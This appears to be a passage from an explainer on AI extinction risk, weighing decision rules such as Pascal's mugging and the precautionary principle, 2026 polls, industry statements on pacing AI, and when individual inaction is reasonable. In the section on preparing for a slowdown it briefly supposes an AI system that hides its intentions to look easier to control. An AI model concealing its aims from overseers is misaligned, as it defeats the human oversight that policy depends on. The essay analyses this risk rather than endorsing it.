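People who agree with him often compare AI with aircraft. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so if each had a 1% chance of crashing, about a thousand would crash every day. Regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The burden of proof is on the manufacturer, which has to show that the plane meets this standard before it carries passengers.

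That is a good argument for making AI companies show that their systems are safe, but a weaker one for a fixed limit of 1%. If regulators ground an unsafe aeroplane, its passengers can take another, but a government that refuses every 1% risk of catastrophe may have no safer alternative. Aviation also became safe partly because investigators studied crashes. LeCun, who makes his own comparison with jets, expects engineers to improve AI in the same gradual way, which they can do after a fault that kills a few hundred people but not after one that kills everybody.

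### Pascal's mugging

The expected-loss rule can also lead to absurd decisions. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion (a 1 followed by 16 zeros). The mugger therefore offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected value of that offer is 100 days, and Pascal values the money in his wallet at one. He can't find a mistake in the calculation, so he hands the wallet over.

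Almost everyone agrees that Pascal shouldn't have paid, but philosophers disagree about why. He could refuse to count probabilities below some limit, though any limit is arbitrary. He could decide that an outcome can only be so good. Or he could notice that another stranger might reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet, and that he has no more reason to believe in one stranger than the other.

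At a probability of 1 to 20%, the extinction warning is not a Pascal's mugging, though critics sometimes call it one because it also multiplies an uncertain probability by an enormous loss. A probability of 1% is a hundred trillion times greater than the one in Pascal's mugging, and people routinely insure their houses against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in any given year.

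The problem also arises for individuals, since one person's donation or career might have only a tiny chance of making any difference. *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists, replies that voting in an election is much the same, and few people think voters are being mugged. But in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub tries the mugging on one of Pascal's descendants without any appeal to magic. He needs only plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

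The argument also depends on how the loss is counted. Some people include everyone who might live over the next million years, which could be trillions of people. With a loss that large, even a one-in-a-billion risk outweighs nearly everything else a government does. A cautious reader can avoid this problem by counting only people who are alive now. If a precaution is still worthwhile, the argument for it doesn't depend on astronomical numbers. The precaution in Gowers's example is still worthwhile on this count, provided that mathematicians can reduce the risk by a meaningful amount.

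### Doomsday arguments and gene splicing

The biologists' warning about recombinant DNA led some opponents of the research to argue, more crudely, that scientists should stop because nobody could rule out a killer germ that might destroy humanity. In *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, Stich (1978) called this the "doomsday scenario" argument and considered it sophistry. It assumes that people should ban anything that might cause a catastrophe. That would rule out nearly all science, since the next compound a chemist makes could conceivably be an uncontainable poison.

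Stich pointed out that a ban might cause a catastrophe too. The climate could change so quickly that farmers would need new crops to prevent a famine, and nobody would know how to make them. He compared the argument to Pascal's wager, according to which people should believe in the Christian God because disbelief risks eternal hell. The wager leaves out the possibility of a jealous god who sends only Christians to hell.

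Bengio objects to a 1% chance, not to every chance above zero, so his position differs from the doomsday argument. It is closer to another principle that Stich considers, that an activity should stop unless people know with considerable assurance that it is very unlikely to lead to disaster. Stich took this principle more seriously, but he objected that it accounts only for an activity's dangers and not its benefits. Bengio's remark also leaves out the benefits.

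Stich suggested that when experts disagree about the odds, we should use the highest estimate that any responsible expert would give, and go ahead if the benefits still outweigh the risks. He was optimistic about gene splicing because an epidemic required several steps in turn, and scientists could measure how likely some of them were. The chance of an epidemic couldn't be higher than the chance of the steps they had measured. For AI, the highest responsible estimate is at least Hinton's 10–20%, and it is hard to think of benefits that would justify that risk if waiting could reduce it. Failing Stich's test means that AI companies lack an easy way to justify their work, but it doesn't mean that they should stop.

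### Better safe than sorry

Many laws and treaties now include some version of the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is fairly mild, since most people would agree that a government needn't wait for certainty. Environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

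In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the stronger kind of precautionary principle gives people no direction at all, because regulating, doing nothing and everything in between all carry risks. The principle forbids building AI if it might kill everyone, but also forbids holding it back if it might cure a disease that will otherwise kill millions. Sunstein says people think the principle gives an answer because they notice only some of the risks. They dislike losing what they have more than missing a gain, and when an outcome is frightening enough, they may stop thinking about how likely it is.

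Sunstein has a point about AI, where "extinction" can sound equally terrible at a probability of 0.01% and at 20%. But the risks on each side may differ in size, and a government that compares them is back to using the expected-loss rule. Sunstein accepts that spending money to guard against a small chance of disaster can make sense, and in later work he defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes.

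Comparing sizes is hard because nobody has reliable probabilities for AI. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a rule for such cases, the core precautionary principle. Under this rule, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if certain conditions hold. They must lack reliable probabilities, the risky option must have outcomes they can't accept, and the cautious option must guarantee an outcome good enough that they care little about gaining more. The threat must also be realistic, which rules out cases like a mugger who claims to have magical powers.

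Extinction from AI meets some of these conditions better than others. The probability estimates are certainly poor, and the outcome is unacceptable. Most readers of the expert surveys would call the threat realistic, though LeCun wouldn't. But a woman with an incurable cancer cares a great deal about what AI might add to present medicine. And slowing down guarantees an acceptable outcome only if nobody else builds a dangerous system in the meantime.

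*There is no core to precaution* uses practices from navigation to argue that no single rule captures what precaution is. A captain in fog may slow down, post a lookout and keep well away from the rocks, and none of these is the one true form of caution. AI policy could also combine several partial measures instead of following one rule, although somebody would still have to decide how much to slow down.

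### What a false alarm would cost

If the danger isn't real, the most serious harm from slowing AI is probably lost medical progress. Stich thought the case for gene splicing was easier to judge than most because its main benefits and risks were both to life and health, so nobody had to put a price on a human life. AI's benefits are more mixed. A year's delay would lead to deaths if it held up a treatment for heart disease, but not if it held up a program that writes advertisements.

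The next table uses the expected-loss rule to show how much of the extinction risk a one-year delay would have to remove to save more lives than would be lost to the delay. Both figures for medicine are invented, and the higher one would be about half of all deaths in the world each year.

| Chance of extinction from AI | If AI medicine would save 2 million lives a year | If it would save 30 million |
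|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24% of the risk | 3.7% of the risk |
| 1% | 2.4% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 24% | Impossible |
| 0.01% | Impossible | Impossible |

Someone who accepts Hinton's estimate should support the delay even if it helps only a little, while someone who accepts LeCun's should oppose it however well it works. If the risk of extinction is 1%, whether to delay depends on how much AI can do for medicine and how much safety researchers can do with an extra year, and people on both sides are mostly guessing about those.

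The other large drawback of a slowdown is that it could concentrate power. To enforce it, somebody would have to know who owns the most advanced chips and what they are running on them, and would need the authority to stop it. A government could use that authority against its opponents. Licences would probably favour the companies that already lead, so if the danger turned out to be imaginary, the world might have needlessly given a few firms and officials control over its most useful technology. Critics of the warnings are right to count this against regulation, but power could also become concentrated without regulation, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence before anyone else would have a great deal of it.

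A false alarm would also make the next warning harder to believe, which would matter if the next one were about mirror bacteria.

### Matching the response to the belief

There are several possible responses between ignoring the warning and banning AI, though people often argue as if those were the only two. The less burdensome ones require much less confidence that the founders are right.

| Response | What someone has to believe | Main cost if the danger isn't real |
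|---|---|---|
| More research | The warning could be right | Money and researchers' time |
| Monitoring and disclosure | Companies may see trouble before anyone else does | Paperwork and some lost secrets |
| Preparing the means to slow down | Clear evidence may come too late to start preparing then | New powers that somebody could misuse |
| Slowing down | The risk is substantial and slowing would reduce it | Delayed cures and other benefits |
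| Banning superintelligence | Nobody can make it safe soon, and a ban would hold | Loss of the benefits for as long as the ban lasts |

Someone with a wide estimate, such as 1% to 20%, can support everything in the first three rows without settling on a number. Even LeCun has some reason to support monitoring, because his reassurance depends on proper safety standards, and somebody has to check that companies meet them.

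The policies people want are often a poor guide to how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at 50% could still oppose a ban because she expects China to ignore it, and someone who puts it at 0.1% could support a slowdown to protect jobs.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement about the middle row. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. It asks the American government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The signatories include Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

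The statement says that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It doesn't call for a slowdown or mention extinction. In a comment beside the statement, John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that signing helps establish common knowledge that the companies may need to coordinate, and that he would like them to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Such common knowledge is useful because a company that privately wants to slow down may not know that its rivals do too. But Amodei and Pachocki gave up very little by signing, and their companies went on building AI.

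There is a good argument for preparing for a slowdown in AI development before anyone knows whether it will be necessary. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is hard to control, in which case the risk of extinction is 50%, and a 90% chance that it is easy to control, in which case the risk is close to zero. Suppose also that people will find out which is true in time to act, and that a slowdown would halve the risk in the bad case, but only if governments had prepared for it. Preparing then reduces the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points (10% of 25). If AI turns out to be easy to control, nobody has to slow down, and the only loss is the money and effort spent preparing. The weakest assumption is that people will find out in time, since a system that hides its intentions could make AI look easier to control than it is.

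### The arguments against slowing down

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Amodei published an essay on 12 September in favour of pacing the growth of AI's abilities, and that three other heads of AI companies, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, publicly endorsed it. The day before, President Trump had said that he had no concerns about extinction but worried that the United States would be in a bad position if it didn't win.

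The most common argument against a slowdown is that China would pull ahead. This argument is strong if superintelligence will obey whoever builds it, but weak if nobody can control it, because the winner would then die along with everyone else. So people who disagree about China are often disagreeing about how hard alignment is. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, raised a simpler objection in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), telling the Associated Press that she couldn't see why Americans had to do something just because the Chinese were doing it.

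Others doubt that an agreement would work. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Inspectors could count missiles, and they could probably find very large data centres too, since those use as much electricity as a city. They would find it much harder to detect a better training method that let a country get the same result from fewer chips.

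A pause might also only postpone the problem. If factories kept making chips while companies paused training, developers could catch up all at once when the pause ended, with less time to notice anything wrong. Safety researchers also often want to study the strongest models, because weaker ones may not have the faults they are looking for. These are reasons to design a slowdown carefully, for instance by limiting chips as well as training. They would be reasons to reject a slowdown only if every available version were badly designed, which some experienced observers of governments expect.

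On 23 September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar presented a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence, the step in the last row of the table. Its penalties are modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons, according to SmarterArticles. Supporting such a law requires confidence about several things at once, including that other countries would pass something similar. The proposal may still be useful because it shows voters what taking the warning literally would involve.

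### What the public thinks

Most Americans tell pollsters that they take the danger seriously, and many did before the resignations. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles reports that 53% said somewhat or very likely, and that 63% thought people would probably lose control of it. In the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, a poll for *Politico* found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. The two polls used different words, and someone can see a "moderate risk" of something she doesn't think "likely". The *Politico* result therefore may not mean that the news had changed people's minds, though SmarterArticles takes it as a sign that it had.

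According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found similar opinions among 2,140 adults surveyed between 24 and 28 September. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and Fortune reports that slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

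A legislator can't tell from these results how much people would give up to keep AI under human control. Keeping control sounds as if it requires no sacrifice, and a pollster who asked whether it was worth waiting five more years for a cancer treatment might get a different answer. The 53% in the YouGov poll is also hard to take literally. If most people thought AI would probably destroy humanity, they would be far more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher, and they don't live as if they believed it. Among people in the same survey who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

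SmarterArticles points out that few people have acted on the warnings. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, in what one organiser called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The article also emphasises that a Gallup poll on Americans' worries didn't include AI. That is poor evidence of indifference, because Gallup chose the 16 subjects and respondents could pick only from those.

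### Whether hearing the argument changes people

An evening event at Harvard in March 2026 gives some idea of how hearing the argument affects people. Nate Soares gave a short talk on why superintelligence could kill everyone, then took questions from a Harvard physics teacher and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey before and after. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies continued unimpeded rose from about 50% to about 70%.

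Most people didn't change their answers. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. The largest changes were among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimates while none lowered them. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. People also became more confident after about an hour, particularly the newcomers.

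The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same sentence, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The comparison includes only half of the people in the room, and Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, or asked whether they had done anything. The result is more reliable evidence about newcomers than about the public. Sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's discussions hardly changed their views after spending 80 hours on the arguments, but that is consistent with this result because they ended up knowing the case far better than a newcomer does.

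Critics of the warnings worry that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

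The experiment with headlines is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, which do have a fixed number of pages and days. A senator who spends a month on a superintelligence bill can't spend that month on a bill about deepfakes, and the experiment can't detect this tradeoff.

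### Looking away

Gowers compares avoiding the subject, for fear of the duties it might bring, with refusing long ago to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*. Somebody had told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. He kept eating meat and felt only slightly uncomfortable. Bengio's reason for avoiding the subject was closer to guilt, because the danger came from his own work.

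Both men avoided weighing the argument, which is easier than believing in a danger and doing nothing about it. People who answer a pollster's question in ten seconds may be doing something similar. They can say that AI might destroy humanity without having to think about what would follow if it were true.

Gowers's later experience suggests that people avoid a question less because of the evidence than because of the burden of facing it. He did eventually eat much less meat, but because of climate change, and then found that he cared more about the animals as well. With AI, he joined an advisory panel before he had made up his mind, and decided that it was time to think harder about the risk. In both cases he found it easier to face the question once he was doing something about it. Campaigners who want people to take extinction seriously might do better to give them something small to do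 than to try to frighten them more.

Other people's calm also makes a danger easier to ignore. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported it. When two actors in the room ignored the smoke and kept writing, only 10% of participants reported it. Participants seem to have taken the actors' calm as a sign that the smoke was harmless. Someone who reads about extinction on a train full of people looking at their phones is in a similar position. An AI researcher in 2015 whose colleagues never brought it up may have been too.

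Many people also don't see what they could do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he was mostly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the robots in *The Terminator*, and said there wasn't really anything he could do to control where AI goes (Fortune). He had thought about the issue rather than avoided it, and his conclusion about his own influence was fairly sensible.

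### When doing nothing is reasonable

The expected-loss rule can help one person decide how to use an hour. Suppose a million people each spend an hour writing to their legislators to ask for a safety law. The campaign has a 1% chance of success, and the law would remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction. If that risk is 10%, the campaign saves an expected 82,000 lives, or about one-twelfth of a life per hour. One of these people could instead give an hour's pay, say $25, to a malaria charity that saves a life for about $5,000, which would save one two-hundredth of a life. On these numbers, writing is the better choice for someone who thinks the risk of extinction is above roughly 0.6%, and donating is better for someone who thinks it is lower.

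But if the campaign's chance of success is one in 10,000 rather than one in 100, she would have to put the risk above 60% for the letter to be the better choice. Nobody knows which figure is closer. So a person can accept Hinton's estimate completely and still spend her time and money on malaria without contradicting herself. She can also go on using a chatbot, because one customer has almost no effect on how fast the companies move.

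Some private precautions make less sense. Coxon told the BBC that colleagues were making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property, according to SmarterArticles. A farmhouse might help in a blackout or a financial panic, but not in a disaster that killed everyone. Perhaps those colleagues expect something short of extinction, or perhaps they are frightened and buying land is a step they can afford to take.

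Doing nothing is harder to defend for people whose actions matter more. A legislator on a technology committee, or an engineer who decides how carefully a company tests its agents, has far more influence than one letter-writer in a million, so even a 1% risk justifies considerable effort from them. Never looking into the question is also harder to defend, because looking takes only an evening or two, and a person who hasn't looked can't know whether she could do something useful.
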